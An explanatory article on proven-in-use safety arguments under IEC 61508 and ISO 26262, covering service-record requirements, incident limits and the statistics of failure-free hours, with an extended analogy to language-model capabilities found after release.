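# Proven-in-use arguments and capabilities of language models found after release

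## What is a proven-in-use argument?

A proven-in-use argument uses a product's past operation to show that it is safe enough for a new use. In its simplest form, the argument is that engineers may trust a product in a new installation because it has worked for a given number of hours without a dangerous failure. Two safety standards accept such arguments under certain conditions: IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts, and ISO 26262, its adaptation for road vehicles. Manufacturers normally comply by developing a product according to prescribed methods. A product that wasn't developed this way can still qualify as "proven in use" if its service record is good enough. The service record documents the product's hours of operation (or the demands made on it), versions, operating conditions and failures.

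The same reasoning is appealing for language models, the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it can mislead. A developer may test a model before release, and millions of people may then use it without anyone seeing it do a particular dangerous thing. This doesn't show that the model can't do it, because people have repeatedly got released models to do things that earlier assessments had missed. In 2022, for example, researchers found that finished models solved harder problems if the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps.

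Companies have tried to justify using software in nuclear reactors solely because it had not failed in the past. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Loebl (2013) recalled working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010. An American company and its partner wanted to put their software into new power reactors because, they said, it had run for four or five decades without failure. Loebl's task was to find reasons in the literature for accepting or rejecting that argument.

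### Hazards, faults and integrity levels

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a chemical reactor vessel that can overheat. A safety function is an action that keeps the hazard from becoming an accident. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives an example in which a sensor registers a jump in temperature, and the control system opens a relief valve and starts emergency cooling. Software determines the response, but the function also depends on the sensor, the wiring and the valve.

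Random failures come from wear, ageing and breakage. An engineer can't predict when a given valve will stick, but with enough valves can estimate how often they do. A systematic fault is a flaw in design or software that is present from the start and causes a failure whenever its trigger occurs. Every copy of the product contains the fault, so replacing a failed unit with a new one doesn't remove it, and a backup running the same program will fail on the same input. Having independent teams write separate programs for the same purpose only partly solves this, because the programs are likely to contain the same errors, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018).

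*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the steps between a fault and a failure. A fault is dormant until an input, called the activation pattern, makes it active. It then produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error reaches the outside and makes the service incorrect, the system has failed. Many errors never get that far, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. According to the paper, most of the development faults that remain in large programs become active only under complicated and rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Testers have trouble reproducing such failures even after seeing one.

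The standards grade how much reliability or rigour a safety function needs. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 operating hours, and SIL 4 at most one in 100 million. ISO 26262 has automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose the ASIL by judging how badly a failure could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and how well a driver could keep control.

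### Why engineers want the argument

Manufacturers make proven-in-use arguments largely to save money. A manufacturer may have a product that works and sells, but that it built before the standard existed or without following it. If it has good logs, it will hope that examining this record costs less than developing the product again with all the specifications, reviews and tests that the standard prescribes. Ladkin and Littlewood mention process-control software that is widely used across Europe but was not developed to IEC 61508. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, add products certified under another standard, and products certified for a lower integrity level that somebody now wants to use at a higher one.

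Buyers also have reasons to use proven-in-use arguments. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021), guidance from an industry body, describes plant operators who must document the safety of components already installed, and designers who cannot find an assessed device for the job. It warns that the standards' requirements are "very demanding". Besides a count of operating hours, the user needs, among many other things, a formal system for collecting failure data, revision records for the device's built-in software, and evidence that the old and new applications are comparable.

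Even a successful proven-in-use argument replaces only some of the standard's requirements. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces an explanation from the standard's publisher that the argument can replace the design requirements against systematic faults. These faults are the hardest to predict by counting failures. Engineers must still calculate how often random hardware faults will cause dangerous failures.

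Proven-in-use arguments still have some merit. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that IEC 61508 gives each SIL a target failure rate but, for software, recommends development methods instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate that rate. A service record is at least evidence of how a program has behaved, whereas good development methods are indirect evidence of its future behaviour.

### Can hours of running tell us about a systematic fault?

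In another message to the mailing list, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Squair (2013) argued that it makes no difference whether software has run for a thousand hours or a million, because the concern is systematic failures, not random ones. If testing misses a fatal flaw and the operating environment happens never to trigger it, the software can accumulate hours of use with the flaw still in it.

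Schäbe and Braband reply by treating a program as a fixed rule that turns the whole sequence of inputs so far into an output. A small set of the possible sequences lead to wrong outputs. The program is deterministic, but its environment delivers inputs more or less at random and occasionally produces one of these sequences. To an outside observer, the failures therefore occur irregularly, much as they would with worn parts. As long as the program and its environment stay the same, a long period without failure is evidence that such sequences are rare in that environment.

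That reply saves the argument but narrows it, because the hours of use measure the program only together with its demand profile (which inputs it receives, in what order and how often). Squair's hidden flaw is still in the program and can cause a failure as soon as the profile changes.

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented example to show how small a change can invalidate a proven-in-use argument. A supplier has 100 temperature sensors in the field, all running the same software version, with over half a million logged hours and no dangerous failure. A new customer wants the sensor for a plant where extreme heat and humidity occur for a few hours every day. In the old plants, these conditions occurred only when something went wrong. Both environments are within the sensor's specification. The supplier has also had to fit new peripheral chips, which behave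 identically on every instruction but raise more error signals in harsh conditions. Occasionally, four signals arrive at once. The software has room to log this event twice; the third time, the log overflows and the program stops. The log never overflowed in the old plants because operators shut the plant down after any period of extreme heat and humidity, and the software restarted with an empty log. In the new plant, the sensor fails about every two weeks, some 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

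An exchange in the same mailing-list discussion, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, described the weakness in logical terms. The argument is an analogy: the product worked in one situation, the new situation is like it, so the product will work there too. This depends on the two situations being alike in the relevant way, and the supplier in Ladkin's story had no way of knowing that the relevant similarity was how often the plant shut down.

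### What a language model is, and how people test one

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. It contains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights, typically so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker can verify. Developers don't write rules for translating a sentence or fixing a program. The model acquires these abilities through training, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, so they cannot list its abilities by examining its design.

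A capability, in the sense that matters here, is a task that a model can be made to perform at a stated rate of success, given stated prompts, tools, computation and training. Each of those conditions is something a user or developer can vary after release:

- The prompt is the text that someone gives the model. Changing it leaves the weights exactly as they were.
- A scaffold is supporting software around the model that supplies tools, memory, repeated attempts or checks. It too leaves the weights alone.
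- Inference compute is the computation spent while the model is answering, for example on a longer "chain of thought", the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer.
- Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a small amount of data, and it does change the weights.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the chain of thought with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered directly gave "sugar cube", while one trained to reason before answering considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and favoured the beans.

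A capability evaluation tests what a model can do by giving it tasks and scoring its answers. When the task is dangerous, such as assisting a cyberattack, a low score is part of the evidence that the model is safe to release. But a low score can have causes other than a lack of capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists accidental instability in the output, ambiguous wording and a scoring program that misreads the answer, and treats a single failed item as only an observation. A whole set of failed items is better evidence, but the testers may have used a poor prompt throughout or given the model no tools. To rule this out, testers try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation.

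### Latent faults and undetected capabilities

A systematic fault and an undetected capability are both present all along but appear only when the right input arrives. This is strictly true of a capability that a new prompt brings out, since the model's weights have not changed since release. A scaffold also leaves the weights unchanged, but the tools it adds provide part of the capability. Capabilities found after fine-tuning are harder to classify, because the training may have created them.

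Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in conventional software that closely resembles prompting a language model. Some programs have a maintenance mode that is switched on by a specific combination of inputs. In that mode, the program displays its internal data and no longer reliably performs its critical function. The maintainers know the combination, but an engineer who buys the software may not. Service records usually omit this mode because no one would log maintenance sessions as operation. If the combination happens to occur among the inputs of a new installation, the software fails there despite having no recorded failures.

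The maintenance mode also shows a limit of the parallel, because the developers put it there on purpose. A fault makes a system depart from correct service, which engineers normally judge against a specification. (Avižienis and colleagues allow for specifications that are themselves inadequate, but even then the system was meant to perform some function.) A capability need not make a model depart from correct service, since nobody specifies the full range of what a general-purpose model should be able and unable to do. A newly found skill at arithmetic, for example, is welcome.

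Proven-in-use arguments for sensors and for language models differ in two practical ways. A sensor that stops working leaves somebody with a problem to report, while a user who gets a model to do something new may be pleased and tell no one. The supplier of a sensor also offers a long run of successes as evidence of safety, whereas a developer who argues that a model is incapable of some dangerous task offers a run of failures, which can occur because testers did not try hard enough.

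Safety arguments for AI can still include operational records. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists logs and measurements from deployed systems as admissible evidence if they are recent, authentic and traceable to a version of the system.

### Three claims that a clean record may seem to support

"No failure has been seen" is a claim about the past, and it is only as reliable as the observers' means of detecting failures. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an engineer's blog post for the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, lists several reasons failures go unrecorded: a redundant channel hides them, users put up with glitches, and software faults vanish before anyone can reproduce them. Some of the units that the manufacturer counts as running may be spares on a shelf. In Ladkin's story, the logger itself was the part that broke. For a language model,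 the equivalent claim is that no tester or user has reported a certain behaviour.

"Failures are rare in this use" goes further, because it draws a conclusion about future use from a sample of past use. A proven-in-use argument can properly support this claim, and one participant in the mailing-list discussion wanted to rename the status to say that the "probability of serious defects is sufficiently low". The claim holds only for one version under one demand profile, and only with some degree of confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood note that statistical evidence alone cannot satisfy a safety requirement that allows no exceptions. For a language model, the claim might be that people who use it as they do today will seldom encounter the behaviour. That is useful to know, but it does not cover someone who spends a week searching for a prompt that produces the behaviour, since that is a different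 use of the model.

The claim that a system cannot do something covers every input, including those nobody has tried. Ladkin and Littlewood observe that the recorded inputs to an operating system are a sparse subset of the possible ones, and that no realistic length of service would change that. Support for the claim has to come from knowledge of how the system works. For example, a sensor without a transmitter cannot broadcast, and a mathematical proof can show that a program never enters a certain state. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a language model will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Someone who claims that a model cannot break into a computer network must also specify the prompts, the tools and the amount of computation, and whether the claim covers fine-tuned versions of the model.

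## What do IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require of a service record?

For a proven-in-use argument, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require the manufacturer to report the number of operating hours, state exactly which product ran for those hours, examine how the old use differs from the new one, and show that it would have heard about failures. The standards differ in how similar the two uses must be and how much failure-free operation they require.

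### Three routes for existing software

IEC 61508 has several parts. Part 2 covers whole systems and their hardware, Part 3 covers software, and Part 7 describes techniques, including the statistics of proven in use (in Annex D). The current edition is the second, from 2010. Clause 7.4.2.12 of its Part 3 deals with "pre-existing software elements": programs, or parts of programs, that someone wrote earlier and an engineer now wants to use in a safety function. The clause offers three routes to the required integrity, as IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a later supplement on reused software, explains:

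- Route 1S is for software that its developers wrote according to the standard.
- Route 2S is for software that is proven in use.
- Route 3S is for software that has neither kind of evidence behind it, so engineers have to examine it afresh.

The 61508 Association (2023) publishes a checklist for assessing software against the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. If the software already has an IEC 61508 certificate, the assessor checks that the certificate covers the same release and configuration, and that the software is compatible with the new system's hardware and programming tools. A certificate can leave out parts of the product, such as its network communication code, and the engineer then needs other evidence for those parts.

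Engineers take Route 3S when the software has too few operating hours for a proven-in-use argument. They write a full specification of what it must do in the new application, as precise as for any other safety software of the same grade. They review and test all parts of the code, identify the credible ways it could fail, and add protection against them. They must also show that any functions the new system doesn't need can't do harm, for example by removing them, disabling them or testing extensively for interference. A short service record doesn't rule a product out, but Route 3S is hard for a buyer who can't see the source code.

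The software needs a safety manual whichever route the engineers take. The manual lists the configuration it covers, its authors' assumptions, the problems that remain open and the rules for the integrator (the engineer who builds the software into a larger system) to follow. The supplier can support these statements from its own records, or the integrator can produce the evidence. Without this evidence, the integrator may not use the software in a safety-related system.

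### What Route 2S requires

Part 3 sets no detailed conditions for Route 2S and refers instead to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which accepts an element only if its function is specified and its service record comes from one configuration. Operating experience has to show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for every safety function using the element to reach its SIL, according to a 2006 draft standard quoted in Schlummer's German doctoral thesis on proven-in-use arguments for cars, *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie* (2012).

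Under the first edition of IEC 61508, the previous conditions of use had to be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close", according to a 2005 IEC explanation that Omron reproduces. If they differed in any way, engineers had to show by analysis and testing that undiscovered systematic faults were still unlikely enough. Clause 7.4.10.3 of the 2010 edition requires an impact analysis of any differences, but Analog Devices points out that it does not specify which differences might matter. The company's engineer suggests differences in the temperature range, the clock speed, how fast the power supply comes up to voltage, and the spread of input values.

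IEC's explanation also requires adequate failure data collection and a sufficient statistical basis for the failure rate. The assessor must consider how complex and novel the product is, how much of the risk reduction depends on it, and what would happen if it failed. A simple switch that backs up two other protections should therefore need less evidence than a new kind of controller that is a plant's only defence against an explosion.

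Engineers may use the product only for the functions and interfaces that meet the conditions. If a controller can raise a pressure alarm and regulate temperature, but every plant so far has used only the alarm, the hours in those plants are no evidence about the temperature control. Even when a product has proven-in-use status, the designer must still obey the limits on hardware architecture, which determine how much redundancy a function needs, and the rules for how the system reacts when it detects a fault.

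The 61508 Association lists the records that an assessor should expect to see:

- The supplier has auditable records of how many copies of the software were running in the field.
- It has calculated the operating hours and can justify the calculation.
- It kept every component of the software under configuration management, a system for controlling and recording changes, throughout the period it wants to count.
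- It can show the assessor the history of faults.
- If it adds up hours from several versions, they form an unbroken series of releases, and it can justify the addition in numbers.

A supplier that introduced configuration management last year can't count the ten years of service before that, even if the product worked perfectly. The condition on versions matters particularly for software, which suppliers often correct or extend. Each release may remove old faults and introduce new ones, so operating hours on version 3 are only indirect evidence about version 7.

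The supplier must then compare the resulting failure rate with the target for the SIL and state the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the method would produce a true bound on the failure rate in 95% of repetitions of the whole observation. For a SIL 2 function that works continuously or at frequent intervals, Annex D gives 30 million hours without failure at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%, according to Analog Devices. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate.

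IEC 61508 also describes a much weaker measure called "field experience", which is easy to confuse with proven in use. Schlummer reports that the first edition required an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least one year of records for this measure. Annex D gives 300 times as many hours for SIL 2. A German rule for nuclear power stations, KTA 3507, requires at least ten units in operation over two years, 10 million hours in total and a confidence level of 95%. When a supplier says that a device has proved itself in the field, the buyer needs to know which of these measures it met.

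### Stricter conditions for software

Part 3 referred to Part 2 for its conditions on software, even though Part 2 excludes software. The 2016 supplement, IEC TS 61508-3-1, states the conditions for software directly, and IEC intended it to replace the reference in a future edition of Part 3. The supplement is a technical specification, which ranks below an international standard. IEC publishes a technical specification when it can't get enough support for a standard or when the subject is still developing.

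The specification covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2, so a manufacturer can't use it to claim that software is proven in use for SIL 3 or SIL 4, no matter how many hours the software has run.

It also requires a far more detailed comparison of the old and new uses. The manufacturer must document every combination of input data that will occur in the new use, every sequence in which the reused functions will run, and the timing within each sequence. All of these must have occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency. Suppose a burner controller receives a stop command during ignition once in every 10,000 starts in the old plants and once in every 100 starts in the new one. Even if the controller has handled this sequence correctly thousands of times, the claim fails because the sequence's relative frequency will be 100 times higher.

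This condition follows from Schäbe and Braband's defence of counting hours, which holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same.

The inputs include data that the hardware generates internally, such as diagnostic signals, as well as data from users and sensors. Most programs have far too many possible combinations of inputs to list, and IEC suggests dividing them into groups mathematically. If a program treats all temperatures between 20 and 80 degrees alike, for instance, the manufacturer might document that range as a single group. But somebody has to understand the code to know that it does, so the manufacturer can't rely on the service record alone. IEC also acknowledges that proven in use can be difficult to demonstrate for inputs such as analogue data or a clock signal.

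Even if the manufacturer documents everything, the software may not behave as it did before, because hidden internal states, such as the contents of a log, can change how a program responds to the same inputs in the same order and at the same speed. The specification therefore further restricts the use of such software.

Finally, the hardware and the demand profile must be identical in the old and new uses, rather than just "sufficiently close". The hardware includes the processor, the memory, the clock and the behaviour of the bus that carries data between components. Ladkin's imaginary temperature sensor would fail both requirements because it has new chips and is used in a harsher plant. Under Part 2, the supplier could have done an impact analysis and still missed the log that overflowed.

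The manufacturer still has to test the software on the hardware that will run it. For each test goal, it must estimate how much confidence the results give and show that this is enough for the purpose. It must also have evidence that its documentation is complete.

A manufacturer could probably meet these conditions for a small function with a few on-off inputs if it had logged every input from the start. For an operating system, it is hard to see how anyone could document all the input combinations that a new application will produce, because, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, recorded inputs are a sparse subset of the possible ones. The specification is still available, and the IEC committee plans to leave the text unchanged until its stability date of 2027.

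### The candidate and its changes in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers proven-in-use arguments in clause 14 of Part 8 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018), alongside other supporting processes such as change management and the qualification of software components. A manufacturer whose argument succeeds receives a "proven in use credit" and may omit development steps that the standard would otherwise require.

The candidate is the exact thing for which the manufacturer makes the claim. According to Schlummer, who analysed a 2010 draft of the standard, it can be a complete system, a function, a hardware or software component, or a result of development work, such as an algorithm, source code or a test specification. A manufacturer might want to move a control unit from one car to another, add a function to an existing unit, take over a part from a different industry, or use a mass-produced component not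 designed for cars.

Another possible reason is that the candidate is older than the standard, but Schlummer sees a contradiction here because the standard's scope excludes systems that were already in production or development when it appeared. Schlummer rejects some experts' conclusion that nobody ever needs a proven-in-use argument, since the clause itself describes situations for using one. The scope of the 2018 edition may resolve the contradiction, because it covers alterations to existing systems and their integration with new ones. A carmaker may therefore need the argument to put an old brake controller into a new car, but not to leave it in an old one.

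The manufacturer first describes the candidate in its old and new uses, including its parts, interfaces, surroundings, and physical and functional properties. The manufacturer must also name the safety goals that the candidate affects, with their ASILs. A safety goal is a top-level requirement that follows from a hazard. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), the first edition of the guideline in Part 10, gives the example of an airbag that could inflate by accident. The safety goal is that the airbag inflates only in a crash that requires it.

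The manufacturer then carries out a change analysis to identify changes to the candidate and its surroundings. In Schlummer's examples, the design may have changed because of new requirements or added functions, and the implementation because of software corrections or a new development tool. The candidate may also now sit in another part of the vehicle, or work with components that have since been updated. Changes to configuration or calibration data count as changes to the candidate if they affect its behaviour in a way that could violate a safety goal, so setting a different threshold can count as a change even if the program code stays the same.

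A manufacturer may treat a change as uncritical if it can show that the change has no effect on the safety of the whole system. ISO 26262 requires only that the old and new uses be identical or highly similar, whereas the 2016 specification for software in IEC 61508 requires identical hardware and an identical demand profile. The looser requirement gives the engineers who do the analysis more responsibility, because the argument depends on their judgement of what could affect safety.

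### Incidents and operating hours

Next, the manufacturer adds up the operating hours of all vehicles that contain the candidate, after observing each one for at least a year of operation. It also counts observable incidents, which are failures reported to the manufacturer that could violate a safety goal and may be caused by the candidate. An incident doesn't have to involve an accident. If an airbag control unit sends a false signal but a second circuit stops the airbag from inflating, the manufacturer should still count the event if it learns of it.

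Schlummer criticises the definition as vague, because almost any fault has some potential to violate a safety goal. Manufacturers sometimes can't establish whether a particular fault could have done so. Two manufacturers with the same repair records might therefore count different numbers of incidents. Carmakers have large databases of warranty and goodwill repairs, but a repair that a driver pays for at an independent garage may never appear in them.

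The standard limits the rate of incidents for each safety goal and gives the minimum number of hours that the vehicles must have run if no incident has occurred. The draft that Schlummer analysed gave the following figures.

| ASIL | Limit on the incident rate | Minimum hours without an incident | Looser interim limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million hours | 12 million | 3 in 10 million hours |
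| B | 1 in 100 million hours | 120 million | 3 in 100 million hours |
| C | 1 in 100 million hours | 120 million | 3 in 100 million hours |
| D | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1.2 billion | 3 in 1 billion hours |

The hours correspond to a confidence level of 70%. Analog Devices applies the formula in the published 2018 edition and gets the same 70% and 12 million hours for a limit of 1 in 10 million. If the candidate has no assigned ASIL, the manufacturer must assume ASIL D. ASIL B and ASIL C have the same values, and Schlummer found no reason for this in the standard.

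The interim limit is for a manufacturer that wants to make the argument soon after production begins, when no incident has occurred but the vehicles haven't yet run long enough. It allows three times the normal incident rate, so a third of the hours is sufficient. Schlummer notes that the standard doesn't justify the factor of three either.

Suppose one million cars contain the same airbag control unit, which has a safety goal rated ASIL D. According to Schlummer, the industry usually assumes that each car is driven for 400 hours a year, so the fleet runs for 400 million hours a year. If no incident occurs, the control unit meets the interim limit after one year and the full requirement after three.

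One incident increases the number of hours required but doesn't automatically end the argument. Schlummer calculates that the minimum rises from 1.2 to 2.44 times the base period. For the airbag control unit, that means 2.44 billion hours, or about six years instead of three. At ASIL C, four incidents would require 589 million hours. The argument fails if the incident rate that the manufacturer calculates from its field data exceeds the limit.

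Some engineers would treat incidents more strictly. Analog Devices describes the view that no systematic failure is acceptable, so the manufacturer should correct the cause and start counting again from zero. The company's engineer has doubts about this, partly because it is hard to tell from a field report whether a failure was systematic. Under ISO 26262, a software correction is also a change to the candidate that the manufacturer must analyse, and it would be hard to argue that a correction meant to prevent a dangerous failure has no effect on safety.

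### How the standards compare

| | IEC 61508:2010, Route 2S | IEC TS 61508-3-1:2016 | ISO 26262-8:2018, clause 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer may claim | Dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the specified function | The same, for reused software and the documented inputs | The candidate violates a safety goal rarely enough |
| Level | The SIL whose target the record supports | SIL 1 and SIL 2 | ASIL A to D |
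| Similarity of old and new use | The same or sufficiently close | Identical hardware and demand profile | Identical or highly similar |
| Confidence | 95% or 99% in Annex D | An estimate for each test goal | 70% |
| What voids the claim | A difference that analysis and testing can't justify, or inadequate failure records | New hardware, or inputs with a different relative frequency | A change that undermines safety, or an incident rate above the limit |

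To support a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, Annex D requires 30 million hours without failure at 95% confidence, and ISO 26262 requires 12 million at 70%. The formula is the same, so the whole gap comes from the confidence levels. Schlummer calls 70% much lower than the 90%, 95% or 99% that statisticians normally use. For ASIL D, 95% confidence would raise the minimum from 1.2 billion hours to 3 billion.

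Hours are easier to collect in cars than in industrial plants. ISO explains that IEC 61508 is aimed at single systems or small numbers of them, while carmakers produce for a mass market. A supplier with 100 sensors running day and night would need about 34 years to reach 30 million hours. A million cars would pass the 12 million hours for ASIL A in less than two weeks, but the manufacturer still couldn't make the claim until it had met the minimum of one year's observation.

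The two standards also use the figures for different purposes. In IEC 61508, the hours are evidence that systematic faults are rare, and engineers account for random hardware faults in a separate calculation. In ISO 26262, according to Analog Devices, the incident rate includes both random and systematic failures. A carmaker can therefore count an incident without first deciding whether the control unit failed because of a worn part or a programming error.

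ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. The 2018 edition explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it. A good service record under clause 14 can show that an emergency braking system seldom malfunctions, but the clause doesn't address whether the system brakes hard enough to avoid a collision when it works as designed. ISO lists the 2018 edition as due for revision, but it remains in force.

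### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has nearly finished a third edition of IEC 61508. It registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, according to IEC records in a national catalogue. Voting on Parts 1, 2 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026. After the vote, the catalogue still listed all three as "in development", and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until the new one is published.

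Part 7 of IEC 61508 will contain a revised Annex D on proven in use, with new wording, explanations and examples. Manufacturers who take figures from the 2010 annex will need to check them against the new one when it appears.

The new edition also addresses artificial intelligence, which it classifies by "software technology class". BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body's page for comments on the draft of Part 3, mentions three such classes and relates them to AI. It refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that classifies AI technology similarly. According to that report, engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified an adequate set of methods for class III. The draft clearly covers class I,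 but its wording leaves open whether it covers the other two.

### Malicious action

The standards contain little about people who deliberately try to make a system fail. The third edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious action in the hazard and risk analysis, the early stage when they identify what could go wrong, but the series sets no other binding requirements on malicious action. Security requirements are in separate standards, such as the IEC 62443 series for industrial control systems.

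Assessors who use the 2010 edition ask some questions about security. Under The 61508 Association's checklist, a software specification should require protection against malicious or unauthorised action where appropriate. The safety manual for existing software should also explain how the supplier has dealt with security, but a supplier that hasn't considered security only has to state this in the manual.

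The omission matters for a proven-in-use argument because an attacker changes the demand profile. Someone who discovers a rare input sequence that makes a controller fail can send it every minute, so the manufacturer's recorded hours of operation can't be used to estimate how often the controller will fail under attack.

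## How much failure-free operation is enough?

The required hours in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 come from the same short calculation. It treats failures as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Engineers should do the calculation themselves because published tables disagree about the results. It is harder to decide whether the calculation applies to a particular piece of software.

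### The rule for a record without failures

If failures follow a Poisson process with an unknown rate of λ per hour, the probability of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). A product that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure and a 5% chance of running for 3,000.

When a record contains many failures, an engineer can estimate the rate by dividing their number by the hours. Ten failures in 100 million hours suggest a rate of one in 10 million. With no failures, as Analog Devices points out, the same division gives a rate of zero, which is unlikely to be true. The engineer therefore asks how high the rate could be before a clean record would be an implausible piece of luck. At a confidence level C, "implausible" means having a probability of 1 − C. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives the upper bound:

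λ(max) = −ln(1 − C) / T

The numerator is 1.2 at 70% confidence, 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. Dividing it by the target failure rate gives the hours of failure-free operation needed. The numerator is also the average number of failures that a product that fails at exactly the target rate would have in that time.

The same factors work for a function that acts only on demand, as long as the target probability of failure is small. To show at 95% confidence that a shutdown system fails on at most one in 1,000 demands, the engineer needs about 3,000 demands without failure.

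The result is a bound on the failure rate, which is easily mistaken for a guaranteed lifetime. Nearly 500,000 failure-free hours give 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 100,000 hours on average. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on assessing software, wrongly states that they give 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. Software that fails exactly once in 100,000 hours on average has only a 37% chance of running that long without a failure.

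If the record contains f failures, the bound is the rate at which f or fewer failures would have a probability of 1 − C. ISO 26262 expresses this with the chi-squared distribution, whose values are in any statistics textbook:

λ(max) = χ²(C; 2f + 2) / 2T

The number of degrees of freedom, 2f + 2, determines which row of the textbook table to use. With no failures, the formula gives the same result as the logarithm. The factors, χ²/2, are as follows.

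| Failures | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 7.75 | 10.05 |

A first failure doubles the required operating hours at 70% confidence but adds only 58% at 95%. A standard with a low confidence level requires fewer hours, but a single failure increases that requirement by a larger percentage.

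### A set of sensors and a fleet of cars

Suppose a supplier wants to show, at 95% confidence, that a sensor fails dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours. The supplier needs 3.0 × 100,000 = 300,000 hours without such a failure. With 100 sensors running day and night, this takes 125 days.

Schäbe and Braband give 300,000 hours as the requirement for SIL 1, as do Ladkin and Littlewood. The table in Annex D of IEC 61508 requires 3 million, according to the copy in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). The figures differ because each SIL covers a range of failure rates. SIL 1 runs from one failure in 100,000 hours down to one in a million, and Annex D uses the strict end of that range, while the 300,000-hour figure uses the lenient end. For SIL 2, the lenient end gives 3 million hours and the strict end 30 million.

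Analog Devices suggests that the strict end may be used out of caution, or because a component is only one part of a safety function and should account for only a tenth of the permitted failures. But an engineer who has calculated that a SIL 2 function may fail 5.3 times in 10 million hours could argue for using that figure, which would reduce the requirement from 30 million hours to 5.7 million.

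The table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce also contains an error. For SIL 1, it gives 3 million hours at 95% confidence but only 460,000 at 99%. Higher confidence requires more hours, and the formula gives 4.6 million at 99%.

For an ASIL D safety goal, ISO 26262 requires 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would take three years to reach that total. A control unit whose incident rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of getting through those three years without an incident. A unit with twice that rate has a 9% chance, and a unit with a tenth of that rate still has an 11% chance of at least one incident. At 95% confidence, the fleet would have to run for seven and a half years, and a unit exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing.

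### Why a deterministic program seems to fail at random

Schäbe and Braband treat a deterministic program's failures as random because its environment supplies the inputs at random. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) makes this precise with an urn. Each time the program runs, someone writes the input on a ball and puts the ball in the urn. The ball is white if the output was correct and black if it was wrong. All balls with the same input have the same colour, because the program is deterministic. But if someone repeatedly draws a ball without looking, puts it back and stirs the urn, the chance of drawing a black ball is always the proportion of black balls in the urn. These draws form a Bernoulli process, the discrete counterpart of a Poisson process.

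Ladkin was replying to a reliability expert who had claimed that the figures in Annex D hold only if all inputs are equally common. In the urn, a more common input appears on more balls. The probability of drawing a black ball depends only on the proportion of black balls, so the figures hold for any mix of inputs, as long as the mix stays the same.

Real programs may contain many faults, each with its own pattern of triggers. Schäbe and Braband cite a theorem by Grigelionis that the combined failures from many such faults approach a Poisson process if each fault is triggered rarely and independently of the others. The environment must also keep triggering the faults in the same way over time, and someone must restart the system after a failure.

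### What the calculation assumes

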